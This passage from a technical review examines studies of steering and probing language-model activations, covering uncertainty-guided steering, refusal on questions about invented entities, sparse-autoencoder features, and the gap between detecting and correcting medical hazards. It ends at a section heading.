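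| Mistral-7B | 46.9 | 29.1 | 35.4 | 45.3, 43.4 | 7.8, 21.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.1 | 34.6 | 43.1 | 35.7, 34.9 | 16.2, 22.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 29.7 | 23.5 | 27.0 | 64.1, 62.9 | 6.1, 10.1 |

Confident errors fell by about 30% on average, but none of the models answered more questions correctly. In Llama-3.1-8B, confident errors fell by 10.1 percentage points, about 6.7 because the model declined to answer and 3.4 because its wrong answers now expressed uncertainty. Correct answers fell by 2.1 points, so the model lost roughly one correct answer for every three wrong ones it avoided. The ratio was one to six in Mistral-7B and about one to two in the 70-billion-parameter Llama.

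If a correct answer earns a point and a wrong one, even if hedged, loses a point, Llama-3.1-8B's score rises from 16 to 21 per hundred questions. The larger Llama gains only 1.5 points. In the abstention experiments, which steered Gemma 3 equally on every question, this kind of score was nearly the same at both extremes of steering. The models and questions were different, but we would expect this contrast if measurement helps direct steering to the questions that need it.

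The control experiment tested whether the direction mattered by replacing it with random vectors of the same strength on the same questions. The random vectors also reduced Llama-3.1-8B's confident errors. On TriviaQA, the rate of these errors fell from 23.3% to 20.1% with random vectors and to 19.0% with the verbal uncertainty direction, so the choice of direction mattered little. It made a large difference on PopQA and NQ-Open. On NQ-Open, the rate fell from 40.2% to 35.2% with random vectors and to 26.2% with the verbal uncertainty direction. To test the measurement in the same way, one could keep the direction and shuffle the strengths between questions.

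Some of the other reported improvements follow almost automatically from the method's design. The correlation between verbal uncertainty and semantic entropy in Llama-3.1-8B rose from 0.34 to 0.55 on average, but the method adds hedging exactly where entropy exceeds verbal uncertainty, so the correlation should rise whenever the steering works. The counts of correct, wrong and declined answers are better evidence because the method does not optimise them directly.

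When a measurement sets the strength of an intervention, errors in the measurement can cause errors in the answer. Llama correctly named Auroras Encore as the winner of the 2013 Grand National, but its longer sampled answers disagreed about details such as the jockey and the winning time. Semantic entropy was therefore high, and after steering the model declined to name the horse. Steering too strongly has a similar effect. When asked for the third river around Manhattan, the model first correctly named the Harlem River. At strengths of 0.14 and 0.70 it still named the river but hedged, and at 1.4 it said it could not verify the name.

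Sampling ten answers before every reply takes a lot of compute. Ji and colleagues also trained probes to predict both quantities from the question's last token, before the model writes anything. On TriviaQA, using the probes' predictions reduced confident errors only from 23.3% to 22.3%, while using sampled answers reduced them to 19.0%. On NQ-Open, the probes did nearly as well as sampling, with 28.5% confident errors against 26.2%.

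### Raising a confidence score

Adding doubt can prevent confident errors without making a model better at the questions. *USteer*, a method from September 2026, pushes the other way, towards higher confidence, and aims to make answers more accurate. Liu, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Alleviating Hallucination in Reasoning Tasks with Training-Free Uncertainty-Guided Steering*, adapted NCI, the score for how closely an activation points towards the predicted token's row in the unembedding. Their version is

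g(z) = (w·z)² / |z|²

where w is the row of the leading token. They apply the unembedding directly to activations a few layers before the end, find the leading token there, and move the activation a fixed distance along the gradient of g, the direction in which the score rises fastest. They repeat this for every token, so the direction changes as the model writes.

In the earlier two-token example, A has the row (2, 0), B has the row (0, 1) and the activation is (1, 1). Token A leads, and the score is 4/2 = 2. The gradient points along (1, −1). A step of length 0.5 in that direction moves the activation to (1.35, 0.65), raising the score to 3.26 and the probability of A from 73% to 89%. As with boundary distance, this happens whether or not A is correct. At the last layer, such a step would normally leave the answer unchanged and make it more probable. A step at an earlier layer can change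 the answer, because a different token may be leading there or later layers may respond to the step in other ways.

Accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks rose by 1.6 to 4.8 percentage points for Llama-3.2-1B and by 0.4 to 2.2 points for Qwen-2.5-3B. Qwen-3-32B gained less than half a point on three benchmarks and nothing on the fourth. Liu and colleagues chose the strength of the intervention separately for each benchmark, and report that too strong an intervention lowered accuracy.

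They acknowledge that their confidence intervals are too wide to establish these gains when the model always picks its most probable token. The largest gain, 4.8 points, amounts to 11 of 229 questions. They also ran Llama-3.2-1B five times on commonsense questions with random sampling. At a low level of randomness, accuracy rose from 50.4% to 53.6%. That difference is well outside the variation between runs, but the intervals for these runs do not account for uncertainty from the choice of questions.

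Steering raised the model's confidence. At the highest level of randomness tested, the average probability of the chosen tokens rose from 0.675 to 0.719, and the average number of different answers in five runs fell from 2.37 to 2.20. Accuracy rose from 45.4% to 48.8%. Some of this gain could come from making the model less random, since halving the randomness without steering raised accuracy to 50.2%. But steering still raised accuracy by about 3 points with no randomness at all, so reduced randomness cannot be the whole explanation.

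The gains were largest on the questions where the model had been least confident. Across the four benchmarks, accuracy rose by 14.4 points on the 5% of questions with the lowest confidence, by 6.7 points on the lowest quarter, and by 2.6 points overall. The other three quarters therefore gained about 1.2 points on average. Liu and colleagues warn that steering may reinforce errors the model already makes confidently.

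The quality of the measurement doesn't explain the gains very well. In Llama-3.2-1B, the final-layer score had an AUROC of 0.52 on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that need several steps, and 0.50 on algebra problems, so it told right answers from wrong ones about as well as chance. Following its gradient still coincided with gains of 4.8 points on StrategyQA and 1.6 on algebra. Either those gains are mostly chance, which is plausible for 11 and 4 extra correct answers, or the gradient helps for some reason other than error detection.

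The evidence suggests that raising this score improves the answers of small models modestly and adds little in the one model above 30 billion parameters.

### When a model can still change course

The effect of a push may also depend on when it is applied. Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, tested this in Llama-3.2-3B as it wrote out its reasoning. They used a method from Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, to estimate how undecided the final answer is at each token. The researcher takes one response, substitutes likely alternatives at each token, and has the model complete the text many times from there. The share of completions that reach each final answer estimates how likely that answer still is. Analysing one response takes millions of tokens.

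To steer a model towards a chosen answer, Zur and colleagues took the difference in mean activation between 500 responses that ended in that answer and 500 that didn't. They added this vector from a given token onwards, sampled ten continuations, and calculated the share that reached the chosen answer. They then subtracted the share that would have reached it without steering.

In their main example, the model has to work out the profit or loss on a book, and the correct answer is a 3% profit. At token 114 the model writes the word "loss", and the probability of the correct answer drops sharply. Steering towards the correct answer works fairly often up to that point, but almost never afterwards. Across tokens, the logarithm of steering success correlated at 0.57 with the logarithm of the correct answer's original probability. The correlation averaged 0.64 over four examples, all of which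 the researchers chose because the model was unsure of the answer.

This pattern could arise even if the vector had the same influence throughout. Suppose it always adds 2 to the log odds of the chosen answer. Steering then raises a probability of 50% to 88%, a gain of 38 percentage points, but raises a probability of 1% to only 7%, a gain of 6 points. The correlation therefore does not show that the activations themselves become harder to move. Either way, the practical advice is to intervene before the model commits to an answer in writing.

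Measuring also worked best at a different point in the text than intervening did. The difference in means separated the two groups of responses most accurately, at about 80%, near the end of the text, where the final answer had probably already appeared. Steering at that point had almost no effect, but the vector that Zur and colleagues took from these late tokens still worked when they added it earlier.

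Because resampling takes so much compute, they also trained a linear probe to predict the probabilities of the final answers from the activation at each token. They scored it by KL divergence, which is 0 when the predicted and actual probabilities match. Averaged over ten questions, the divergence was 0.11 with Llama's own activations, 0.19 with activations from another model, Gemma 2-2B, run on the same text, and 0.85 for always predicting the most common answer. Most of the predictable information was therefore in the text, and Llama's activations seem to add some. Part of the gap between the two models' scores could reflect other differences between them, such as the size of their activations.

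## Questions about things that do not exist

The only good response to a question about an invented country is to say that the country doesn't seem to exist, so these questions are a clean test of whether a model acts on what researchers can measure in its activations. In June 2026, Galeone and colleagues used them to compare the direction that best detects a behaviour with the direction that best controls it. They worked mainly with the chat version of Gemma 2-2B, which has 26 layers, and began with a behaviour for which a single direction is enough.

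### Code fences

When asked for JSON, a common data format, Gemma always wraps its reply in a code fence, a line of three backticks that makes a chat window display the text as code. If the prompt forbids fences, it never uses one. The first token of the reply is either the backticks or an opening brace. The researchers subtracted the backticks' row in the unembedding matrix from the brace's row and scaled the result to length 1.

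The score along this direction separates activations that lead to a code fence from those that don't, and adding the direction at layers 20 to 25 removes the fence. Every reply had a fence at strengths below 2.5, and none did from 3.5 up. The replies without fences were still valid JSON, with correct answers to some easy sums. None of 100 random directions had any effect.

Like the difference between the rows for "queen" and "king", this direction both measures and controls a choice between two tokens, almost as a matter of arithmetic. At the last layer, the score along it tracks the brace's lead over the backticks, and adding the direction increases that lead. The difference in means between fenced and unfenced prompts gave a nearly perpendicular direction. The format case therefore shows that one vector can both measure and control such a choice, but not that a separately found detection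 direction would also have controlled it.

### Detecting Norlandia

The other behaviour was making up answers to questions such as "What is the capital of Norlandia?" A linear probe on the last token of the prompt perfectly separated 50 invented entities from 50 real ones from layer 5 onwards (AUROC 1.000). The length of the name's embedding vector, before any layer has processed it, classified 83% of the entities correctly, which suggests that part of the signal is just unusual spelling. The researchers reply that one attention head also distinguished obscure real entities from famous ones (AUROC 0.993), so the activations seem to reflect how familiar an entity is to the model.

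Gemma nevertheless made up answers to about 70% of the questions about invented things. Galeone and colleagues tried several ways of using the detection signal to prevent this:

- The difference in means between invented and real entities separated them perfectly, but adding it made Gemma refuse less often and fabricate more.
- Switching off the 500 neurons that best told the two groups apart did not change its behaviour.
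- A second detection direction, built from words, reduced fabrication from about 70% to 40% when they added it at layers 20 to 25, with no false refusals on 50 real questions.

The last intervention only partly succeeded, but it cut fabrication by more than 40% with no measured drawbacks, so it is hard to call it failed control.

### Two directions made from words

The second detection direction and the refusal direction both come from the unembedding. For each, the researchers chose words that might open one kind of reply and words that might open the opposite kind. They averaged the unembedding rows for the words in each list and subtracted one average from the other.

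| Direction | Words added | Words subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | I, Unfortunately, There, It, This | The, In, Paris, Tokyo, 1 |
| Refusal | No, cannot, doesn't, I | The, Yes, is, It |

The cosine between the two directions was 0.12, an angle of about 83 degrees. This cosine is about six times the chance level, so Galeone and colleagues describe the link as weak but real.

The word lists alone could produce this number. "I" and "The" are on the same side in both directions, while "It" is on opposite sides. Suppose all the words had perpendicular rows of equal length. Each word has a weight of 1/5 in the detection direction and 1/4 in the refusal direction, so "I" and "The" each add 1/20 to the dot product and "It" subtracts 1/20, for a total of 0.05. Before scaling, the directions have lengths of 0.63 and 0.71, so the cosine is 0.05/(0.63 × 0.71), or 0.11. Removing "It" from the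 refusal list would raise the cosine to 0.24.

Real unembedding rows are neither perpendicular nor equally long, so this doesn't prove that the overlap explains the result. But it means the 0.12 may provide little evidence about how Gemma treats invented entities. The researchers report that they tried five variants of each direction and found the same contrast between format and hallucination.

The difference in means doesn't have this problem, because it doesn't depend on a choice of words. Its cosine with the refusal direction was −0.06. Its cosine with the word-based detection direction was only 0.11, although both separated invented from real entities almost perfectly. Many directions can detect the same thing, so there is no single "detection direction" whose angle one could measure.

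### The proposed cause

Galeone and colleagues trace the gap to the unembedding. At layer 25, invented entities scored 49.8 higher than real ones along the detection direction, nearly seven times the average difference for random directions. They scored 24.9 lower along the refusal direction. When the prompt was "Capital of Norlandia?", applying the unembedding at this layer gave "Nor" a probability of about 99%, so Gemma was about to repeat the name. Removing the detection component hardly changed that probability.

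The researchers argue that copying the name drowns out the detection signal, because the rest of the activation is typically about 12 times as long as the part along the detection direction. Gemma does copy the name, but the evidence that this causes the fabrication is thin. The researchers found an even larger ratio for real entities. In a space with 2,304 dimensions, almost any single direction makes up a small part of an activation, and for a random direction the rest would be about 48 times as long. Repeating the name also doesn't commit Gemma to making something up, since "Norlandia is a fictional country" begins the same way.

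### Rotating by 15 degrees

If detection and refusal have different directions, a mixture might work better than either. Galeone and colleagues started from the word-based detection direction and turned it towards the refusal direction by an angle θ:

d(θ) = cos θ × detection + sin θ × refusal⊥

Here refusal⊥ is the part of the refusal direction perpendicular to detection, scaled to length 1. At 15 degrees, the weights are 0.97 and 0.26, and the cosine with the refusal direction rises from 0.12 to 0.37.

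The researchers chose 15 degrees after a small trial, then tested it on 115 harder questions. The obvious fakes had invented names, such as Karvistan, while the subtle ones involved plausible dates, institutions or events, such as the Treaty of Valmora. The push had a strength of 15, about a fifth of the activation's length.

| Questions | Number | Without steering | With the rotated direction |
|---|---|---|---|
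| Obvious fakes | 30 | 40% refused | 73% refused |
| Subtle fakes | 30 | 13% refused | 60% refused |
| Real, easy | 25 | 100% correct | 100% correct |
| Real, obscure | 20 | 100% correct | 95% correct |
| Real, but odd-sounding | 10 | 60% correct | 60% correct |

Gemma wrongly refused one of the 55 questions about real things, which was about Bosch's *The Garden of Earthly Delights*. At a strength of 10, it wrongly refused none, but refusals rose only to 57% on the obvious fakes and 33% on the subtle ones.

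The gain on questions about nonexistent things is too large to be due to chance, even with 30 questions in each group, but the exact rates are uncertain. With 18 refusals in 30, the true refusal rate could plausibly be between 42% and 75%, and with one false refusal in 55, the true rate of false refusals could be nearly 10%.

The researchers did not test the unrotated detection direction on these questions, so it is unclear whether the rotation contributed anything. In the earlier trial, with 20 invented entities, Gemma refused 12 without steering, 17 with the detection direction alone, 18 with the 15-degree rotation and 16 with the refusal component alone. The differences between the three steered results are far too small to rank the directions, and they do not support the claim that the refusal direction steers better than the word-based detection direction. The paper reports a random-direction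 control for format but not for refusal.

### Four models with similar angles

Using the same word lists, Galeone and colleagues found cosines between 0.12 and 0.20 in Gemma 2-2B, Gemma 2-9B, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen-2.5-1.5B. In Gemma 2-2B, the cosine was 0.1197 before chat training and 0.1200 after. They conclude that pretraining fixes the geometry. The results could also be explained by chat training barely changing the unembedding, and by the same overlap between the lists raising the cosine in every model.

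The models behaved very differently despite the similar angles. Both Gemma models usually fabricated answers, Qwen refused about 40% of the time, and Llama refused every time. Adding the rotated direction to Qwen raised refusals to 93%, and subtracting it from Llama made it fabricate answers 80% of the time. Neither intervention harmed answers about real entities, but these tests used only 15 invented and 15 real entities per model. Gemma 2-9B resisted steering, and the paper gives no comparable refusal rate for it.

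Galeone and colleagues see Llama as evidence that detecting and refusing are separate processes. They argue that because its detection direction is nearly perpendicular to its refusal direction, its refusals must depend on some other path. That doesn't follow, because a layer can use one direction as input and another as output. Suppose a layer computes

h' = h + (h·d)r

where d and r are perpendicular. Pushing h by 10 units along d raises the score along r by 10 after the layer, although the cosine between them is 0. The Llama experiment itself also counts against separate paths, since the direction that made it fabricate was mostly the detection direction.

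Their other conclusion, that the angle does not predict whether a behaviour is steerable, is much better supported. They give three reasons. When they built the detector from data, its cosine with the steering direction was close to chance for both format and hallucination, so the angle did not distinguish the steerable case. The apparent alignment for format came from using the same vector to detect and to steer. Many nearly perpendicular directions also detect invented entities equally well, so the cosine depends on which one a researcher picks.

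They suggest asking instead whether the direction that steers a behaviour also detects it. The direction for format did, with an AUROC close to 1, and the refusal direction detected hallucination with an AUROC of about 0.7. The test is worth trying, but two behaviours are too few to show that it is reliable.

### Features for known and unknown entities

Galeone and colleagues also tested a feature from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. The feature, at layer 22, was active on 88% of invented entities and on no real ones, but amplifying it by a factor of up to 50 did not change how often Gemma refused.

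Ferrando and colleagues had found directions for unknown entities in the same model. These were also features of this kind, and adding one made the model decline nearly all questions. Their best feature for unknown entities, at layer 15, is active on "20 Angry Men", and the matching feature for known entities is active on "12 Angry Men". Removing the unknown-entity direction from every weight matrix that writes to the residual stream sharply reduced refusals. Adding the known-entity feature made Gemma invent facts about a non-existent basketball player it otherwise declined to discuss.

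Ferrando and colleagues also found a plausible mechanism. Some attention heads in later layers retrieve facts from the position of the entity's name. Adding the unknown-entity feature made these heads attend less to the name, and adding the known-entity feature made them attend more. Galeone and colleagues steered at layers 20 to 25, which would miss some of this effect because two of the main heads are in layers 18 and 20. Their steering was also only about a tenth as strong relative to the activation. But very strong steering can backfire. When asked where the player Leo Barnhorst was born, Gemma normally made up a birthplace. It declined to answer at a steering strength of 200, but at 500 it described him as a professional soccer player.

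### Values that occur naturally

The strength of the steering matters. In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) repeated the unknown-entity experiment with 400 new questions. Steering at the published strength raised abstention from 33% to 79%. It also raised the feature's value to about 118, while the highest value on any unsteered question was about 32.

They then changed the feature only at the last token of the entity's name. Setting it to a high but natural value of about 15.5 raised abstention only from 37.0% to 38.5%, which is within the margin of error. Setting it to 118 raised abstention to 49.0%. The feature can control abstention, but its normal variation seems to contribute little.

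A test with alternative names gave a similar result for the known-entity feature. Gemma's accuracy was 11.2 percentage points higher when questions used an entity's common name, such as "Battlefield Play4Free", instead of a rare one, such as "BFP4F". Copying the whole activation from the common-name prompt into the rare-name prompt recovered almost all of this gain, but copying only the feature's value recovered none.

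Che and Li also swapped values between matched questions about known and unknown entities. "Installing" puts the unknown entity's value into the known entity's question, which should increase abstention if the value is enough to cause it. "Removing" puts the known entity's value into the unknown entity's question. The table shows the share of the natural difference in abstention that each swap accounts for.

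| What they swapped | Installing | Removing |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown-entity feature, Gemma 2-2B | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Known-entity feature, Gemma 2-2B | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Difference in means, Gemma 2-2B | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| Difference in means, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.89 | 0.07 |

None of the four single-feature effects was distinguishable from zero, though with 148 pairs of questions, the study could have missed small ones. The difference in means had much larger effects. In Gemma, abstention was 27.7 points higher on unknown entities than on known ones, and removing the value along this direction eliminated about 17 of those points. In Llama, the natural difference was 44.8 points. Installing the value produced about 40 of those points, but removing it eliminated only about 3. Later parts of the network may have compensated for the removal, or the same information may have been available at other tokens.

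Galeone and colleagues first found that adding a difference in means between real and invented entities made Gemma fabricate more. Che and Li complicate this result, because they found that a similar direction in the same model influences abstention in the expected way. One likely reason for the difference is that Che and Li changed the activation at the entity's name in layer 15, where later layers could still use it, and kept to values that occur naturally. The two studies also compared different entities, so where they intervened may not fully explain the difference.

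### A direction that works both ways

The clearest success is in a larger model. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) measured how familiar Polish entities were to 12 models, of which only Gemma-4-12B declined to answer without being prompted to. Brzezinka steered this model along a familiarity direction at a single layer. Pushing towards unfamiliarity raised refusals on well-known entities from 24% to 100%, and pushing towards familiarity lowered refusals on unknown ones from 73% to 0%. The resistance that Galeone and colleagues found in Gemma 2-9B therefore does not apply to all models above a few billion parameters.

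Even here, measuring and intervening gave different results in one respect. Among unfamiliar athletes, the familiarity score barely predicted which ones Gemma-4 would refuse to discuss (AUROC of about 0.6), though later layers predicted these refusals well. Familiarity can evidently affect the decision, but other factors matter too.

### Steering the first word

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) compared several ways of finding a refusal direction, using 784 factual questions, many about events after the models' training data ends. To check whether the probes were only detecting clues in the wording, Kazei compared them with classifiers given only the question. The probes predicted whether the model would refuse or give a wrong answer more accurately than the best such classifier, by 7.4 percentage points in Qwen3-1.7B and 16.3 in Gemma 2-2B.

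In Qwen3, the directions fell into two groups. The first group came from data and included probes and the difference in means. Its directions had cosines of 0.33 to 0.59 with one another. The second group was a feature that promotes the word "As" and a vector that Kazei optimised to produce refusal openings such as "As of my knowledge cutoff". These two directions had a cosine of 0.64 with each other and 0.09 to 0.27 with the first group. They needed smaller pushes to change the first word, but were no better at separating refusals from wrong answers.

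This fits Galeone and colleagues' results, in which only word-based directions reduced fabrication. With a push nearly as long as the activation, Qwen3 began 97% of its formerly wrong answers with a refusal opening, but only 30% became refusals. In the rest, it went on to give an answer. Forcing Qwen3 to start with those words, without changing any activation, produced about the same share of refusals. Gemma 2-2B gave similar rates, 30% to 40%, with pushes no longer than the activation, compared with 3% to 20% for random directions.

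Kazei's two groups of directions also support the view that the angle between two directions is a poor guide to their steering effects. The probe's direction and the feature for "As" were 81 degrees apart, but a large enough push along either one produced responses that opened like refusals.

### What a model does by default

Training may explain the contrast between Llama and Gemma better than geometry does. IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box* reports that Anthropic's researchers found Claude declines unfamiliar questions by default, and that signals of a known entity override this default. Claude declined to answer a question about an invented person, Michael Batkin, until the researchers added signals suggesting that the name was familiar.

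Kazei found the opposite default in Qwen3-1.7B, which attempted an answer unless something in the question, apparently a recent date, triggered a refusal. Llama-3.2-3B refused 97.5% of the questions about recent events that it failed to answer correctly. Kazei notes that Meta trained its Llama 3 models to refuse questions they would otherwise answer confidently and wrongly, and that the reports on Qwen3 and Gemma describe no equivalent training that Kazei could find. But Ferrando and colleagues quote a statement in Google's Gemma 2 report that the model's training data included examples that encourage refusals, so the difference in training may be one of degree.

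### Refusing and correcting

All these interventions aim to make a model decline to answer, which is easier than making it answer correctly. Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, tested seven models with 117 million to 7 billion parameters on 500 trivia questions. Just before each answer, they pushed activations forward or backward along a hallucination direction, at three strengths. None of the 42 combinations of model and push turned a wrong answer into a correct one.

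A rate of exactly zero is surprising, because any intervention that changes many answers should correct a few by luck. The pushes may have been too weak to change much or strong enough to garble the text, and Roy and colleagues acknowledge that the calibration may have been poor. But Kazei also found no direction that reliably produced correct answers in Qwen3. Kazei's explanation is that a model can always begin a refusal, but a correct answer requires a particular fact, which a push along a general direction does not supply.

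## Medical errors that can be detected but rarely corrected

Errors that a model makes despite having the information it needs are a fairer test of whether interventions can correct answers than questions about invented entities. Two medical studies from 2026 examined such errors. In one, a probe could detect which cases described a danger to a patient, but the model often missed the danger in its replies. In the other, a model failed questions it usually gets right. Steering corrected some errors in both studies, but in most settings it caused about as many new ones.

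### Four attempts to correct missed hazards

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, gave two models 400 short medical cases. Physicians had judged 144 of them to contain a hazard that needed action, such as a drug interaction or an emergency in pregnancy, and the other 256 to be benign. The models replied in free text, and a program counted a hazard as caught if the reply contained a phrase from a fixed list, such as "call 911" or "call your doctor".

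One of the models, Qwen 2.5 7B, caught 65 of the 144 hazards (45%) and wrongly flagged 16% of the benign cases. A linear probe trained on Qwen's activations, averaged over all input tokens, separated hazards from benign cases far better, with an AUROC of 0.982 at the best layer. Basu and colleagues call this difference a knowledge-action gap and tried four interventions to close it.

The first used the other model, Steerling-8B, which passes part of its computation through 33,732 named concepts. Each concept has a value between 0 and 1 that can be overwritten. For each case, the researchers picked the 20 concepts most associated with its type of hazard and tried several values. The best value was 0, which switches the concepts off, although one would expect switching them on to help.

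For the second intervention, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on Qwen's activations at layer 14. They then set the 20 features most associated with hazards to their average values across the hazards Qwen had caught.

The last two were almost the same. Both added the difference in means between caught and missed hazards at the last token, one at layer 22 and the other at layer 23. The table gives the results, with random concepts, features or directions as controls.

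| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Caught hazards lost | Random control: corrected, lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts switched off (Steerling, physician-written cases) | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 | 26, 29 |
| Autoencoder features (Qwen) | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 | 0, 0 |
| Difference in means, layer 22, strength 1 | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 | none |
| Difference in means, layer 22, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 | none |
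| Difference in means, layer 23, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 | 7, 7 |
| Difference in means, layer 23, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 | none |

The Steerling result has little to do with correcting errors, because the model's replies hardly depended on whether a hazard was present. It flagged 35% of hazards and 30% of benign cases. If an intervention replaced each reply with a new one that had a 36% chance of raising an alarm, Steerling's usual rate on the physician-written hazards, it would correct about 30 of the 85 misses and lose about 30 of the 47 catches. This is close to what happened with random concepts.

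Setting the autoencoder features changed none of Qwen's outputs. The researchers suggest that later layers compensated for the change. This seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, since adding a vector at one layer did change Qwen's replies in the other experiments. A change that was too small or a fault in the code would give the same result, and the study doesn't test the method on a behaviour that this kind of intervention is known to affect. The autoencoder also had little training data, with only 62,662 activations for 16,384 features, or fewer than four per feature.

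The difference-in-means vector did help at high strength. At a strength of 10, Qwen caught 80 hazards (56%) instead of 65. At a strength of 5 in layer 23, Qwen caught a net 10 more hazards with the vector and a net 6 fewer with a random one, so the direction seems to matter. The researchers ran out of computing time before testing a random vector at a strength of 10.

The vector was built from the same 144 hazards it was tested on, which should favour it. Its effect is also reported only for hazards. A vector that made Qwen add "call your doctor" to every reply would score very well on this measure, so judging the result also requires a count of false alarms on the 256 benign cases.

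### What the probe's 0.982 measures

A physician wrote half of the 400 cases for research, and the other half were real messages from a health programme for patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. The two halves had very different shares of hazardous cases.

| Source | Hazards | Benign cases |
|---|---|---|
| Written by a physician | 132 | 68 |
| Real messages | 12 | 188 |

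A classifier would do well without any medical knowledge if it recognised only the source of each case and ranked physician-written cases as more hazardous than real messages. If we pair every hazard with every benign case, 67% of the pairs have a physician-written hazard and a real benign message, so the classifier ranks them correctly. It ranks 2% of the pairs the wrong way round. In the other 30%, both cases come from the same source, which counts as half right. The AUROC is therefore 0.67 + 0.30/2, or about 0.83 when calculated from the unrounded percentages.

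Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) reported a well-known example of this problem in medical imaging in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They trained a network on chest X-rays from two hospital systems, one with a far higher rate of pneumonia. Predicting pneumonia from the hospital system alone gave an AUROC of 0.861. The network reached 0.931 on the pooled X-rays, but only 0.805 and 0.733 within the individual systems.

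Basu and colleagues report Qwen's replies separately for each source, but give the probe's AUROC only for all 400 cases together. The probe must still have done much more than recognise the source. An AUROC of 0.982 means it misranked 1.8% of all positive-negative pairs, and pairs of two physician-written cases make up 24.3% of the total. Even if every misranked pair were among these, the probe's AUROC on the physician-written cases would be 1 − 1.8/24.3, or about 0.93.

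The same calculation gives a much weaker guarantee for the real messages, which are the kind a clinic would receive. Only 6.1% of the pairs consist of two real messages, so the AUROC on real messages alone could be as low as 0.71. Even a direct measurement would be imprecise, because the real messages include only 12 hazards.

The probe may also depend heavily on vocabulary. Its AUROC was 0.964 at the earliest layer, where the model has done little processing beyond looking up the words. A classifier that used only the text, like the ones Kazei used as a comparison, would show how much the activations add. If word counts predicted danger nearly as well, the probe's success would be weak evidence that Qwen understands which patients are in danger.

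### How large the gap is

The headline gap of 53 percentage points is the probe's AUROC of 98.2% minus the 45.1% of hazards that Qwen's replies caught. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because only the second depends on how readily the model flags a hazard. A model with a perfect AUROC could catch 45% of hazards or all of them, depending on its threshold.

The 45% is also too low. The prompt told Qwen that a care coordinator was passing on the patient's message, so Qwen often wrote something like "contact the patient's healthcare provider". The program looked for "call your doctor" and counted such replies as misses. When the replies were scored with a better list of phrases, Qwen caught 73% of the hazards.

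Basu and colleagues argue that the faulty list should not bias the comparison because it affected steered and unsteered replies equally. But if the better list is right, Qwen caught about half of the 79 hazards counted as missed. Some of the 19 corrections may then be only changes in wording, and the steering vector, which contrasts caught with missed hazards, may partly encode how Qwen phrases its advice.

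Other research on triage, the sorting of patients by urgency, confirms that scoring can matter this much. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) tested six leading commercial models on the four cases behind a widely reported failure rate. The error rate was 17% with the original multiple-choice format and 50% with free text. Every free-text answer marked wrong recommended seeing a doctor the same day, which the scoring counted as not urgent enough.

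The probe had another advantage: it learned what the physicians counted as a hazard from their labels. Their categories included privacy concerns and patients not taking their prescriptions, which together made up 37 of the 144 hazards. Qwen had only a general instruction to look for clinical hazards, and a sensible reply to a privacy concern might not contain any of the urgent phrases. Part of the gap may therefore come from different definitions of a hazard.

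### A threshold set too high

If a model ranks patients well but flags too few emergencies, a researcher may be able to fix it by changing the threshold, without changing its activations. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) make this argument about ChatGPT Health, a consumer product that caught only 48% of emergencies in an earlier test. They asked several models, including GPT-5-mini, which reportedly powers the product, for the probability that each patient needed emergency care. Ranking the cases by these probabilities gave AUROCs of 0.95 to 0.99.

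The best threshold depends on the costs of the two kinds of error:

threshold = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed emergency)

If missing an emergency is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the model should send the patient to hospital whenever the probability of an emergency is above 1/11, or 9%. Telling GPT-5-mini in plain words that a missed emergency was five or ten times as serious as a false alarm raised the share of emergencies it caught by roughly half, with no increase in false alarms.

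Even there, the threshold doesn't fully explain the missed emergencies, because ChatGPT Health caught fewer than a threshold on GPT-5-mini's probabilities would have caught at the same false-alarm rate. The 64 emergencies were also variations on only four cases.

It explains less about Qwen 2.5. On the physician-written cases, Qwen's replies flagged 47% of the hazards and 32% of the benign cases. A score with an AUROC of 0.93 would normally catch over 90% of hazards at that false alarm rate. So Qwen's replies weren't just a cautious version of the probe's ranking, although the faulty phrase list accounts for some of the difference. Telling Qwen the costs might not help much either, since Yamin and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini hardly responded to them when it couldn't reason before answering.

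### Reading the case and choosing the answer

The probe also averaged over the whole input, while the difference-in-means intervention acted on the last token. In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) compared these token positions on 60 cases from a single benchmark, which avoids the problem of mixed sources. They trained probes to detect whether the correct answer included emergency care. The table gives the AUROCs for multiple-choice prompts.

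| Model | While reading the case | Where the model chooses its answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.954 | 0.871 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.993 | 0.836 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.999 | 0.525 |

The high scores on the left support the view that models represent urgency well while they read. The drop on the right suggests that some of this information doesn't reach the point of decision in an easily readable form. If so, a probe on the whole input overstates how much information the model has when it answers.

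The figure for Qwen3-8B shows the limits of that reasoning. The model gave an acceptable answer in 75% of the cases, and it computes its answer from the activation at that token, so the activation must contain a good deal of information about urgency by the last layer. The probe used features from a sparse autoencoder at one earlier layer, and that autoencoder reconstructed activations with an error of about 34%. The autoencoder may have lost the information, or the information may not yet have reached that token's activation.

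Fraile Navarro and colleagues also tried interventions, which changed at most 2 of 60 answers in Gemma 3 4B. The interventions targeted features linked to the answer format, not to urgency, so they don't show whether steering along a direction for urgency would work.

### Questions a model usually gets right

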